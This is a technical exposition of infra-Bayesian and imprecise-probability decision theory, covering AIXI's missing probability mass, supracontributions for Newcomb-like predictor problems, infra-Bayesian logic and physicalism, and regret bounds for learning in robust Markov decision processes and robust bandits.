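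Wyeth and Hutter point out that you don't have to take it literally, because a program that stops printing may have no more predictions to make while the world continues. They therefore assign the loss at $x$ to the set of all infinite sequences that start with $x$, without dividing it among them, just as the forecaster's missing 0.2 was put on "dry or rain". In the three-program mixture, the 1/4 from program C counts towards "starts with 0" but not towards "starts with 00" or "starts with 01". The core then contains every way of dividing that 1/4 between the two continuations, so after a 0, the probability of another 0 can be anything from 1/2 to 1.

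They value policies with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected value over the core. It also equals an ordinary expected value under $P$, provided that you value each history that breaks off as if it continued in the worst possible way. So both readings can use the same probabilities, and they differ only in the value of a history that breaks off:

- If the agent has died, the history is worth the rewards received so far.
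- If the program has stopped predicting, the history is worth the rewards received so far plus the lowest rewards that could follow.

The two values are the same when the lowest possible reward is 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if there are also finitely many possible rewards, the Choquet integral gives AIXI's usual value function. AIXI then behaves the same way whether its designers think of the missing probability as death or as ignorance.

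The readings differ when rewards range from −1 to 0. The worst continuation gives a reward of −1 at every step, so the fatal action is worth −1 under the ignorance reading, and an agent that could get −0.1 by staying alive does so.

### The perilous environment

The readings can also disagree when every reward is positive. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The discount at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$, so the discounts sum to one.

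An agent that always takes action 1 gets a value of 1. If it always takes action 2, it receives the reward at step $t$ only if it has survived $t$ risks, which has probability $2^{-t}$. Under the death reading, the value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=2\cdot\frac{1/4}{1-1/4}=\frac{2}{3},$$

so the safe policy is better.

Wyeth and Hutter remark that the Choquet value of the risky policy is higher, because 0 is not a possible reward in this environment, but they don't calculate it. The following arithmetic is not from their paper. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so if the program stops predicting, the worst continuation pays 1 at every later step. The agent can therefore count on at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. It also gets an extra 1 at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so the value is

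$$1+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=1+\frac{1}{3}=\frac{4}{3}.$$

The risky policy is now better than the safe one, by 4/3 to 1.

The reversal comes from the assumption that rewards continue, not from pessimism. The figure of 4/3 is already the worst case, so the risky policy does better than the safe one under every distribution in the core, and any of the standard rules for choosing with a credal set would select it. If the interaction really does end, the agent is counting rewards for steps that will never take place. If the program has only stopped making predictions, the death reading makes the agent reject a policy that gives at least as much reward as the safe one at every step.

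The result also depends on which rewards count as possible. If the lowest possible reward is $m$, which can't be more than 1 here, the same calculation values the risky policy at

$$\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2m}{3}.$$

The two policies tie when $m$ is 1/2. If the designers add 0 to the list of possible rewards, the value of the risky policy drops to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe policy, even though the environment still gives only rewards of 1 or 2 while it responds. Anyone who uses the worst case must therefore justify the lowest reward on the list, because it can determine the agent's choice even if it never occurs.

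If you instead subtract 1 from both original rewards, the lowest reward becomes 0, and under both readings the risky policy is worth 1/3 and the safe one 0.

### What a computer can approximate

Wyeth and Hutter found that the worst-case reading has an unexpected technical advantage. The probability that a sequence ends at exactly $x$ is hard to approximate because it is a difference between weights that a computer can only approximate from below.

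In the three-program mixture, suppose a sequence is worth 1 if it stops after a single 0 and nothing otherwise, so the expected value is 1/4. At an early stage, B and C have each printed one 0, and the estimated value is 1/2. It falls to 1/4 when B prints its second 0. In a larger mixture, such estimates can keep rising and falling, so you can't use any of them as a lower bound.

The worst-case rule avoids this. Further output can only rule out continuations, so the worst outcome still possible can't get worse. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous and lower semicomputable, and the probabilities of histories are lower semicomputable, then the Choquet value is lower semicomputable too. The same holds for the value of the best policy. Under the death reading, the value may not be lower semicomputable when some rewards are negative. The most general utilities for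 finite histories don't correspond to any Choquet integral.

Continuity means, roughly, that the distant future makes less and less difference to the value of a history. Without it, there may be no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a single reward of $1-1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which it first takes action 1. It should take the action at some point, but waiting one more step is always better.

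The computational advantage is limited, because earlier work had already shown that a limit-computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's performance without needing values that a computer can approximate from below. Values can also lose this property when the agent conditions on observations, because conditioning divides one weight by another. Wyeth and Hutter answer that the policy chosen at the start remains optimal later, except after histories of probability zero, so the agent can keep using unconditioned weights for the futures still open to it. Approximation from below may be more useful for AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, because it can help prove that AIXItl approaches AIXI as those limits increase.

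### Doubts about both readings

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's chance of dying, and there are reasons to expect that it often won't. A short program might stop after its thousandth percept, whether or not anything dangerous happens then. Another program might keep returning blank percepts after the agent's machine has been destroyed, so no probability is missing even though the agent is dead.

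Sterkenburg raises a related objection to treating the loss as the end of the universe. Predicting binary sequences is appealing partly because you can encode any learning problem as a binary sequence. You could then encode the end of the universe in the sequence too, so you wouldn't need a gap in the probabilities to represent it.

The ignorance reading still lacks a justification for pessimism. The worst-case rule's better computability makes it convenient, but is not evidence that an unpredicted future will go badly. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it might be better to look for a philosophically justified normalisation, as Solomonoff did. In the perilous environment, however, Solomonoff's normalisation removes the chance of termination and values the risky policy at 2. That value would be right if the missing probability were only a defect in the program, but seriously wrong if half of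 the attempts really were fatal.

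## How can lost probability represent a predictor of the agent's own choice?

Suppose you can take one or both of two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B is closed and contains either $1 million or nothing. A predictor who is never wrong has already put the million in box B if you will take only that box, and left it empty if you will take both.

This is Newcomb's problem, and the standard theories disagree about it. *Causal decision theory* judges an act by what it causes. Your choice can't change what is already in box B, and taking box A as well always adds $1,000, so under this theory you should take both. *Evidential decision theory* judges an act by what you should expect given that you chose it. Taking only box B is evidence that it holds the million, so under this theory you should take only box B.

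Predictors also cause problems for learning agents. Kosoy told Filan that problems like Newcomb's are inherently non-realizable, because an agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating it. An infra-Bayesian agent instead treats the prediction as completely unknown, and its model deletes the probability of any case in which the prediction is wrong. The missing mass is the probability of a contradiction and, unlike AIXI's missing mass, it counts in the agent's favour.

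### Graded sets of distributions

The calculations use losses, from 0 for the best result to 1 for the worst. A *supracontribution* is a closed convex set of sub-distributions that contains zero and everything smaller than its members. One sub-distribution is smaller than another if it gives no outcome more weight. The expected loss of a supracontribution $\Theta$ is the largest that any member gives:

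$$E_\Theta[L]=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_x\theta(x)L(x).$$

Including the smaller sub-distributions never changes this maximum, because losses are never negative. But it does give every probability distribution $p$ a grade of membership, which is the largest factor you can multiply $p$ by and stay inside the set:

$$\Gamma(p)=\max\{t\in[0,1]: tp\in\Theta\}.$$

The forecaster's set contains (0.5, 0.3), the values for dry and rain, and every pair in which neither value is larger. The distribution (0.625, 0.375) has a grade of 0.8, because multiplying it by 0.8 gives (0.5, 0.3). An even chance of dry and rain has a grade of 0.6, and certain rain has a grade of 0.3. The expected loss of the whole set is the largest value of $\Gamma(p)E_p[L]$, which is a distribution's expected loss multiplied by its grade.

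You can turn any credal set into a supracontribution by adding everything smaller than its members. The original members then have a grade of 1, and distributions with lower grades never affect the maximum. Joe Halpern had already studied weighted probability measures, but he and Leung minimise the largest weighted regret instead of the largest weighted loss.

Missing mass adds no loss, so it counts as the best possible result. An adversary who wants to maximise your loss therefore gains nothing from the part of a branch that vanishes. With non-negative rewards, missing mass would instead count as the worst result. When losses are converted to rewards, a sub-distribution becomes an affine measure whose constant is its missing mass.

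### A process that stops at a contradiction

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that sees only an observation at each step, not the full state of its world. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a *fuzzy supra-POMDP*, the state and action instead determine a supracontribution, and the adversary may pick any member of it.

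To model a predictor, you let the hidden state contain a predicted policy and the observations so far. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible series of observations. Each episode of the problem then works as follows:

1. The adversary picks any policy as the prediction.
2. As long as the agent's actions match that policy, observations have the probabilities that the problem specifies for it.
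3. If an action departs from the policy, the next supracontribution contains only zero, so all the probability on that branch disappears.
4. When the episode ends, the adversary picks a new prediction.

The agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The table gives the expected losses for Newcomb's problem and two others, depending on whether the prediction is right.

| Problem | Agent's policy | Right prediction | Wrong prediction | Worst case |
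|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take one box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | take both boxes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR blackmail | pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| | refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| | refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

In Newcomb's problem, winning the million is a loss of 0 and winning only $1,000 is a loss of 1. A wrong prediction always leads to a contradiction, so the adversary can't increase your loss by predicting wrongly. If you take both boxes, the adversary predicts that correctly and you get $1,000. In this model, you never get the $1,001,000 that taking both boxes would be worth if box B were full.

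If you used non-negative rewards and counted the missing mass as 0, the adversary would always choose the wrong prediction. Both policies would then have a worst-case value of 0, so the model would give no reason to prefer either.

### Blackmail and a coin toss

*XOR blackmail* separates the two standard theories the other way round. Your house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would cost you $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether you have termites and can predict what you will do. He sends you a letter saying that either you have no termites and will pay him $1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. He sends it only if this is true.

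If your policy is to pay, the letter arrives whenever there are no termites. You lose $1,000 in 99 per cent of cases and $1 million in the other 1 per cent, so your expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If your policy is to refuse, the letter arrives only when you have termites, and your expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Paying therefore loses an extra $990 on average and does not make termites any less likely.

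The adversary can't make refusing worse by mispredicting it. If he predicts that you will pay, the letter arrives with probability 0.99. When you refuse, that probability disappears. The remaining 0.01 is the case where you have termites and get no letter, which again gives an expected loss of 0.01.

Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is evidence that your house has no termites. Causal decision theory and the infra-Bayesian calculation both recommend refusing.

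In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. If we scale loss so that winning $10,000 is 0 and losing $100 is 1, getting nothing has a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. Paying has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, while refusing has a loss of 0.990 because you get nothing either way.

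An agent following either standard theory refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads, because paying can then only lose it $100. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because it compares whole policies, and that comparison still includes the tails branch.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |
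| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |

Kosoy described the behaviour to Filan as more or less equivalent to functional decision theory. Under that theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of the procedure that both you and the predictor run.

### When both boxes are transparent

The match with functional decision theory breaks down in one version of *transparent Newcomb*, where you can see into both boxes before you choose. Suppose the predictor fills box B only if you would take just that box on seeing it full. The best policies take one box when box B is full, and it doesn't matter what they do when it is empty. The model gives a different answer:

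| If B is empty | If B is full | What you really get | Real loss | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1 million | 0 | 1 |
| one box | both boxes | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| both boxes | one box | $1 million | 0 | 0.999 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Suppose an agent's policy is to take both boxes if box B is empty and one box if it is full. The adversary predicts that the agent would take both boxes either way, so box B is empty and the agent takes both. The prediction is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so no contradiction arises and no probability is lost. The agent learns to expect an empty box and has no reason to prefer one box to two if it ever sees a full one.

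The model does handle the version in which the predictor leaves box B empty only if you would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. You then always find B full and leave with $1,001,000. If the adversary mispredicts what you would do on seeing B empty, then B is empty and your choice contradicts the prediction.

Adding a little noise fixes the version that failed, but only over many episodes. Suppose the predictor fills box B 1 per cent of the time even when it predicts that you would take both boxes on seeing it full. If you would in fact take one box, that false prediction has a 1 per cent chance of being contradicted. This doesn't help in a single episode, because taking one box and taking both each have a worst-case loss of about 0.99. But when the episodes are repeated, the false prediction loses 1 per cent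 of its remaining mass in each one.

Over 1,000 episodes, the adversary does best by mispredicting about 100 times. That leaves about 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of the probability mass, and about a tenth of the episodes go badly, so the average loss is about 0.04. The average loss for always taking both boxes stays at 0.99. The number of episodes needed to bring the worst-case average loss down to about 0.04 depends on the noise. If the predictor fills the box by mistake only once in a million times, it takes about ten million episodes.

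### When the model and the problem agree

These cases differ in whether they satisfy a condition called *pseudocausality*. A problem satisfies it if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that any policy $\pi$ is also optimal if it differs from $\pi^*$ only in situations that never arise under $\pi$.

The noiseless full-box problem fails this test. If you always take both boxes, you only ever see box B empty, and you would do the same in that case under the optimal policy that has you take both boxes when B is empty.

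Suppose the problem repeats forever, and a discount $\gamma$ makes later episodes count for less. Let $V_\gamma$ be the smallest worst-case loss in the model, averaged with these discounts, and let $L^*$ be the smallest expected loss in one episode of the actual problem. If the problem satisfies pseudocausality, then

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}V_\gamma=L^*.$$

Policies that become optimal in the model as $\gamma$ approaches 1 also become optimal in the problem.

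The loss in the model can't be lower than $L^*$, because the adversary can always predict correctly. It doesn't stay higher either, because the agent can follow $\pi^*$ in every episode. Under pseudocausality, any prediction that then raises the loss above $L^*$ has some chance of contradicting what the agent does. For some fixed $\kappa<1$, each episode with such a prediction leaves at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the remaining mass, so at most $\kappa^m$ is left after $m$ of them. The adversary therefore can't benefit from more than a limited number of harmful mispredictions, which hardly matter to a patient agent.

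The theorem concerns the long run, so the model can still rank policies badly if you face the problem only once, as the noisy boxes show.

Kosoy has defended the failure in the noiseless case. A learner has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, so it is unreasonable to demand that the learner keep following that hypothesis's optimal policy afterwards. On this view, a fair decision problem should satisfy pseudocausality. One critic replied that a good learner should find a way to solve even problems that violate pseudocausality. Kosoy suspects this is impossible but has not proved it.

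### What the modeller puts in

An earlier version of the theory used rewards and the Nirvana trick. In *Belief functions and decision theory*, "Nirvana" is an observation that ends the history and counts as infinite reward. Each possible policy has its own environment with that policy built in, and the agent reaches Nirvana if it departs from that policy. An adversary who wants to minimise reward therefore chooses the environment whose built-in policy matches the agent's own.

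The same work considers counting Nirvana as a reward of 1 at every later step, which is mathematically cleaner but may not deter a misprediction about a situation that is very unlikely or far in the future. Deleting probability has a similar weakness, which is why the noisy boxes need so many episodes. With an infinite reward, any positive chance of a contradiction is enough to deter the misprediction. *Belief functions and decision theory* also allows Nirvana an arbitrarily small but non-zero weight in cases that would otherwise have probability zero.

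Critics found the trick artificial. If you are going to ignore the cases where the predictor is wrong, you could just delete them, and giving them infinite value first only makes it look as though the theory has derived something. Deleting the probability answers part of this objection because it removes those cases directly, but someone still has to decide which cases to delete. A causal decision theorist thinks that if you took both boxes after the predictor had filled box B, you would get $1,001,000. The model excludes that case from the start, so it can't show that the causal decision theorist is wrong.

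The predictor's accuracy is an assumption as well. For a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, you would specify that people who take one box find the million with probability 0.9 and people who take both find it with probability 0.1. The expected winnings are then $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The state still has to contain the agent's actual policy, so the contradiction only keeps the policy in the state the same as the agent's and no longer represents a mistake by the predictor.

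The model also assumes that the agent doesn't randomise. Suppose a predictor puts a prize in whichever of two boxes you are not going to take. If you choose either box for certain, your loss is 1. If you toss a fair coin, half the probability vanishes whatever the prediction, and the model gives a loss of 0.5. That is right if the predictor can't foresee the toss. If it can, you never win the prize and your loss is 1. To represent a predictor that foresees the toss, you would have to include the result of the toss in the predicted policy.

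The approach adds a way to learn. Kosoy criticises the standard theories for assuming that the agent already knows how its world works. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat the predictor model as one hypothesis among many, and if that hypothesis is true of a repeated Newcomb's problem, the agent must eventually take one box to keep its regret low. The model still has to be among the agent's hypotheses, and a list of states can become enormous. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, a policy must cover 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies.

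### Combining beliefs by intersection

*Infra-Bayesian logic* is an attempt to describe such hypotheses with short formulas. It treats each supracontribution as a statement. The statement "A and B" is the intersection of A and B, and "A or B" is the smallest supracontribution that contains both. The set of all sub-distributions represents "true", and the set containing only zero represents "false".

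Suppose one forecast gives dry 0.7 and rain 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. Each forecast becomes a supracontribution when you add every sub-distribution that gives no outcome more probability than the forecast does. A sub-distribution in the intersection of the two sets can give dry at most 0.5 and rain at most 0.3. These are the original forecaster's numbers, with 0.2 missing. The missing mass measures how far the forecasts conflict. Two identical forecasts never conflict under intersection, though they can under Smets's rule for independent sources.

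In this logic, "and" does not always distribute over "or". One example is the statement "the coin is fair, and it lands heads or tails". "Heads or tails" is always true, so the statement is equivalent to "the coin is fair". In ordinary logic, it is also equivalent to "the coin is fair and lands heads, or the coin is fair and lands tails". That equivalence fails here. "Fair and heads" allows at most 0.5 on heads and nothing on tails, while "fair and tails" allows the reverse. The smallest supracontribution that contains both has a total mass of at most 0.5, so it leaves out the fair coin.

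Researchers hope to use the logic to build an infra-Bayesian version of AIXI, in which hypotheses with shorter descriptions get more weight. The first-order form of the logic works over finite sets and covers simple decision processes. The higher-order form, which also allows statements about statements, still lacks a satisfactory semantics (a mathematical account of what its formulas mean).

One difficulty is that the operations need to be continuous, so that a small change in a statement makes only a small change in the result, but intersection is not continuous. For example, the intersection of "the reading is exactly 0.5" and "the reading is exactly 0.5 + 1/$n$" contains only zero for every $n$. In the limit the two statements are the same, and their intersection suddenly becomes the whole statement. Researchers have tried several kinds of mathematical space to avoid such problems, but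 none has worked, and they don't know whether the obstacle is technical or more fundamental.

### Looking for the agent inside the universe

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses sub-distributions to remove the fixed boundary between an agent and its world. AIXI, by contrast, describes the world only through its own observations. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel turns black. For AIXI, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black is only slightly more complicated than the ordinary laws, because the agent can describe that event simply. A physicist would find this hypothesis absurd, since nothing in physics singles out that camera.

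A physicalist agent instead has hypotheses about the whole universe. It searches each hypothesis for places where its own source code is running, and expects to see the inputs that the code receives there. The agent is unsure about physics and about what programs output, so its belief is a supracontribution over pairs that each combine a physical universe with a set of program outputs.

You can tell whether a universe is running a program from the outputs that universe allows. Suppose a program prints 0 or 1. In some universes a lamp is on exactly when it prints 1, and in others there is no lamp. You test a proposed set of allowed outputs by changing the output in every possible way, deleting the probability of any result outside the set, and checking that what remains still belongs to the original belief.

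If the lamp is on, the set {0, 1} fails the test, because changing the output to 0 gives a case the belief excludes. The set {1} passes, because the same change deletes everything and leaves zero, which every supracontribution contains. Without the lamp, both sets pass. So only a universe with the lamp fixes the program's output. The test needs sub-distributions because deleting cases leaves a total probability below one.

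For this kind of agent, a predictor who runs its code is another place in the universe where that code is running. According to Kosoy, a physicalist agent would take one box in a repeated version of the full-box problem, even without noise. But if the agent first presses button A or button B, and the predictor fills box B only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed, the agent may take both boxes. This is because it doesn't regard the version that pressed the other button as itself, and so doesn't expect anyone to be able to predict that version.

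Physicalism also has an uncomfortable consequence called the *monotonicity principle*. A physicalist agent must act as if its utility function never gives an event negative value, so it can't treat creating a suffering person as bad in itself. Some critics think this is a fatal flaw, and one has argued that the same problem arises in infra-Bayesianism more generally, given some reasonable extra assumptions.

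## Can an agent plan and learn when each hypothesis is a set?

In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and the agent's action determine a reward and the probabilities of the next state. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces those probabilities with a credal set, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set. Planning can be almost as easy as with ordinary probabilities if the agent knows the sets, but learning them from experience is harder.

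### Planning for the worst case

Suppose you own a machine that is either working or broken each morning. A working machine earns 10 a day at full speed and 5 at low speed. At full speed, it breaks by the next morning with probability $b$, which is between 0.25 and 0.75. At low speed, it never breaks. A broken machine earns nothing, and a mechanic fixes it by the next morning with probability $m$, also between 0.25 and 0.75. Future earnings are discounted by a factor of 0.8 per day.

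In 2005, Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, studied how to solve such problems. The method adds a minimum to the Bellman equation, the usual tool for planning:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in C(s,a)}\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Bigr].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $C(s,a)$ is the credal set for the next state, and $\gamma = 0.8$ is the discount. $V(s)$ is the most you can guarantee on average from state $s$ onwards.

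To solve the equation, start with a value of 0 for both states and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After one pass, a working machine is worth 10 and a broken one 0. On the second pass, the worst case for full speed is $b$ = 0.75, so full speed is worth 10 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0) = 12. Low speed is worth 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13. Low speed stays ahead from then on, and the values settle at 25 for a working machine and 12.5 for a broken one. You can check that full speed is no better at those values:

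- low speed: 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 25
- full speed: 10 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 12.5) = 22.5

If you had set both probabilities to 0.5, the middle of their ranges, running at full speed every day would have been worth 30, and you would have chosen it.

### Why the sets have to factor by state

The robust equation takes a separate minimum in each state, so it can combine probabilities that never occur together. Suppose $b$ and $m$ are always equal because both depend on the softness of one part. A soft part breaks often but is easy to replace, and a hard part breaks rarely but is difficult to replace. The worst case for running at full speed every day is then $b = m = 0.75$, which gives a value of about 28.6 and is still better than running at low speed.

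Low speed is still optimal under the equation. Full speed every day has a value of only 20, because the equation combines $b$ = 0.75 with $m$ = 0.25, which describes a part that both breaks easily and is hard to replace. The equation is exact only when any distribution allowed in one state can occur with any distribution allowed in another. This rectangularity condition also keeps plans consistent. Without it, the equation gives a safe lower bound but may make you too cautious. To use the link between $b$ and $m$, you would have to evaluate whole policies under each possible softness, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

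All of this assumes that the agent already knows the credal sets. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, say that most work on learning in robust Markov decision processes also assumes that each credal set is a ball around a central distribution and that the agent trains on data from the central distributions. These assumptions suit a robot that trains in an accurate simulator before moving to a real factory, but not an agent that has to learn directly from a world nobody can simulate well.

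### Robust bandits

Theorists often study learning first in *bandit* problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options, called arms, and no state carries over between rounds. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) introduced a version in which each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set. Later papers call these problems *robust bandits*.

At the start, an adversary picks the true hypothesis $h^*$ from a class that the learner knows. Each of the $T$ rounds then has four steps:

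1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The adversary picks a distribution $P_t$ from the credal set $h^*(x_t)$.
3. Chance draws an outcome $y_t$ from $P_t$, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$.

The adversary may pick a different distribution each time and may react to everything that has happened so far. If you knew $h^*$ but not the adversary's choices, the most you could guarantee per round would be

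$$V^*=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h^*(x)}E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)].$$

The learner's regret is its shortfall from that guarantee:

$$R_T=T\,V^*-E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Bigr].$$

Kosoy gives the example of an algorithm that sets a town's traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. A hypothesis specifies the average number of leisure trips and the average number of trips on the crossing road. It doesn't specify how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, because that depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights.

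The example has no figures, so suppose there are 1,000 leisure trips a day, 500 drivers on the crossing road and a one-minute cycle at both junctions. If a road's light is red for a fraction $f$ of the cycle, a driver meets a red light with probability $f$ and then waits 30$f$ seconds on average, so the average delay is 30$f^2$ seconds. If every light is red half the time, each driver loses an average of 7.5 seconds per junction. The total is 1,000 × 7.5 + 500 × 15 = 15,000 seconds a day, however the leisure trips divide between the junctions. No other setting guarantees a lower total, so regret includes only the delay above 15,000 seconds.

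### How this differs from regret in hindsight

Adversarial bandit theory measures a learner's regret against the best single arm in hindsight. Suppose everyone went to the beach every day for a month. The best setting in hindsight would have kept the cinema road's light permanently red and made the beach road's light red for a third of each cycle, for a total delay of 10,000 seconds a day. A learner that kept all the lights equal would have a hindsight regret of 5,000 seconds a day but no robust regret.

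The figure of 10,000 assumes that everyone would still have gone to the beach under the other setting. Drivers may respond to the lights, so nobody can check this. Adversarial methods give good guarantees when there are only a few arms, or when the reward on each round depends on the arm in a regular way. But traffic lights have infinitely many settings, and a small change might make drivers switch routes abruptly. The robust theory requires only that the credal sets vary regularly with the arm. In exchange, its benchmark is lower, and a learner that meets it may still miss an obvious pattern such as a month of beach trips.

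How much of the pattern the learner misses depends on the hypothesis class. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner has to keep its regret low against all of them. If four-fifths of leisure trips always go to the beach and the class contains a hypothesis with that constraint, the benchmark improves to about 13,500 seconds. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis will do well in a friendly environment, because its average reward will be close to or above the best guarantee of any true hypothesis.

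Partial descriptions relax realizability here because a hypothesis about the town can be true without predicting where people go. Appel and Kosoy apply the same idea to a household robot, which could use ordinary probabilities for how its arm moves objects and credal sets for how people behave.

### Square-root regret

Kosoy's learning algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence. It picks the most optimistic one (the one with the highest guaranteed reward) and repeatedly plays that hypothesis's best arm. Once the average outcome is informative enough, it discards the hypotheses that don't fit and picks again. It doesn't matter whether the chosen hypothesis is true while the rewards are at least as high as guaranteed, and lower rewards show that it is false.

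Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on worst-case regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Playing 100 times as many rounds raises the bound on total regret about tenfold and lowers the bound on average regret per round about tenfold. The bound depends on the number of parameters in a hypothesis but not on the number of arms, which may be infinite. In some problems with a clear gap between hypotheses that favour different arms, regret grows only logarithmically.

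The bound also depends on the angle at which a hypothesis meets the edge of the set of outcomes. Suppose the outcomes fill a disc of radius 1 and each hypothesis confines the average outcome to a straight line across it. A line 0.99 from the centre extends 0.14 to either side of its midpoint. If the line moves outwards by 0.01, it touches the disc at only one point. An error of 0.01 in the hypothesis can therefore change the worst case by 0.14. The theory assumes that such lines always cross the edge of the disc at more than some minimum angle, and the bound gets worse as that minimum shrinks.

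A more awkward restriction is that each hypothesis must consist of equations about the average outcome, such as "leisure trips average 1,000 a day". Kosoy found that inequalities on the expected reward, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.4", often lead to poor regret bounds. People usually state imprecise beliefs as lower and upper bounds, so the theory excludes some of the most natural hypotheses. The learner also generally has to see more of the outcome than its reward. If it sees only a single reward, an equation either fixes the average reward or doesn't constrain it. Treating the square and higher powers of the reward as extra outcomes avoids this problem.

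### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy asked which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn. They adapted the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which earlier work had defined for ordinary probabilities. The idea is that a good action should either earn nearly as much as the best one or help the learner tell the hypotheses apart. The coefficient is the smallest regret the learner can guarantee, if it may randomise between actions, against all the hypotheses that would be hard to distinguish from its current estimate.

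With credal sets, "hard to distinguish" works in only one direction. Suppose the estimate says that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a hypothesis says between 0.3 and 0.7. Every distribution in the estimate fits the hypothesis, so no data from the estimate could count against it. The reverse isn't true. Appel and Kosoy therefore define the distance from a set $\Psi$ to a set $\Phi$ as

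$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\ \min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu).$$

If you measure $D$ by the difference in the probability of heads, the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is 0, but the distance from the hypothesis to the estimate is 0.1.

This version of the coefficient also puts a sub-distribution over the hypotheses. A hypothesis whose squared distance from the estimate is twice the permitted limit can still have a weight of 0.5, so half of its regret counts. The missing mass here reduces the importance of hypotheses that the learner's observations will soon separate from its estimate. It doesn't represent ignorance, stopping or a contradiction.

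The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret differ, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow like $T^{c}$ for some $c$ below 1.

The same framework covers problems with several steps. An "arm" can be a whole policy for an episode, and the outcome is then everything that happens during it. For robust Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the bound after $T$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, is

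$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

An earlier bound was $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$. If you ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once $T$ exceeds $S^7A/H^6$. With two actions and ten steps, that happens after 20 episodes for ten states and after 200 million for 100 states.

Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes for which regret in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so aiming to keep it low would be hopeless here. They give no efficient algorithm for their own bound, and they don't know whether any efficient algorithm has regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. An efficient algorithm does exist if the agent can see its opponent's moves, but an agent that uses credal sets to represent its ignorance usually has no opponent to watch.

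### A learner that runs in reasonable time

Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with a *polynomial-time* learner, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball in any number of dimensions, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis requires the arm $x$ and the average outcome $y$ to satisfy

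$$Cy+Bx+d=0$$

for some matrices $B$ and $C$ and some vector $d$, which the learner doesn't know.

The simpler of their two algorithms writes each arm and average outcome as a single vector $w=(1,x,y)$. The vectors that satisfy the equation all lie in one flat subspace. The learner approximates the part of the subspace it has seen with an ellipsoid,

$$\{w: w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w\le 1\},$$

where the matrix $V$ determines the size and shape. It plays in blocks of $n$ rounds:

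1. Start with an ellipsoid so small that it contains no vector of the form $(1,x,y)$.
2. If some arm has no possible outcome inside the ellipsoid, choose that arm. Otherwise, find each arm's worst reward among the outcomes inside, and choose the arm for which this is highest.
3. Play the chosen arm for $n$ rounds and average the outcomes.
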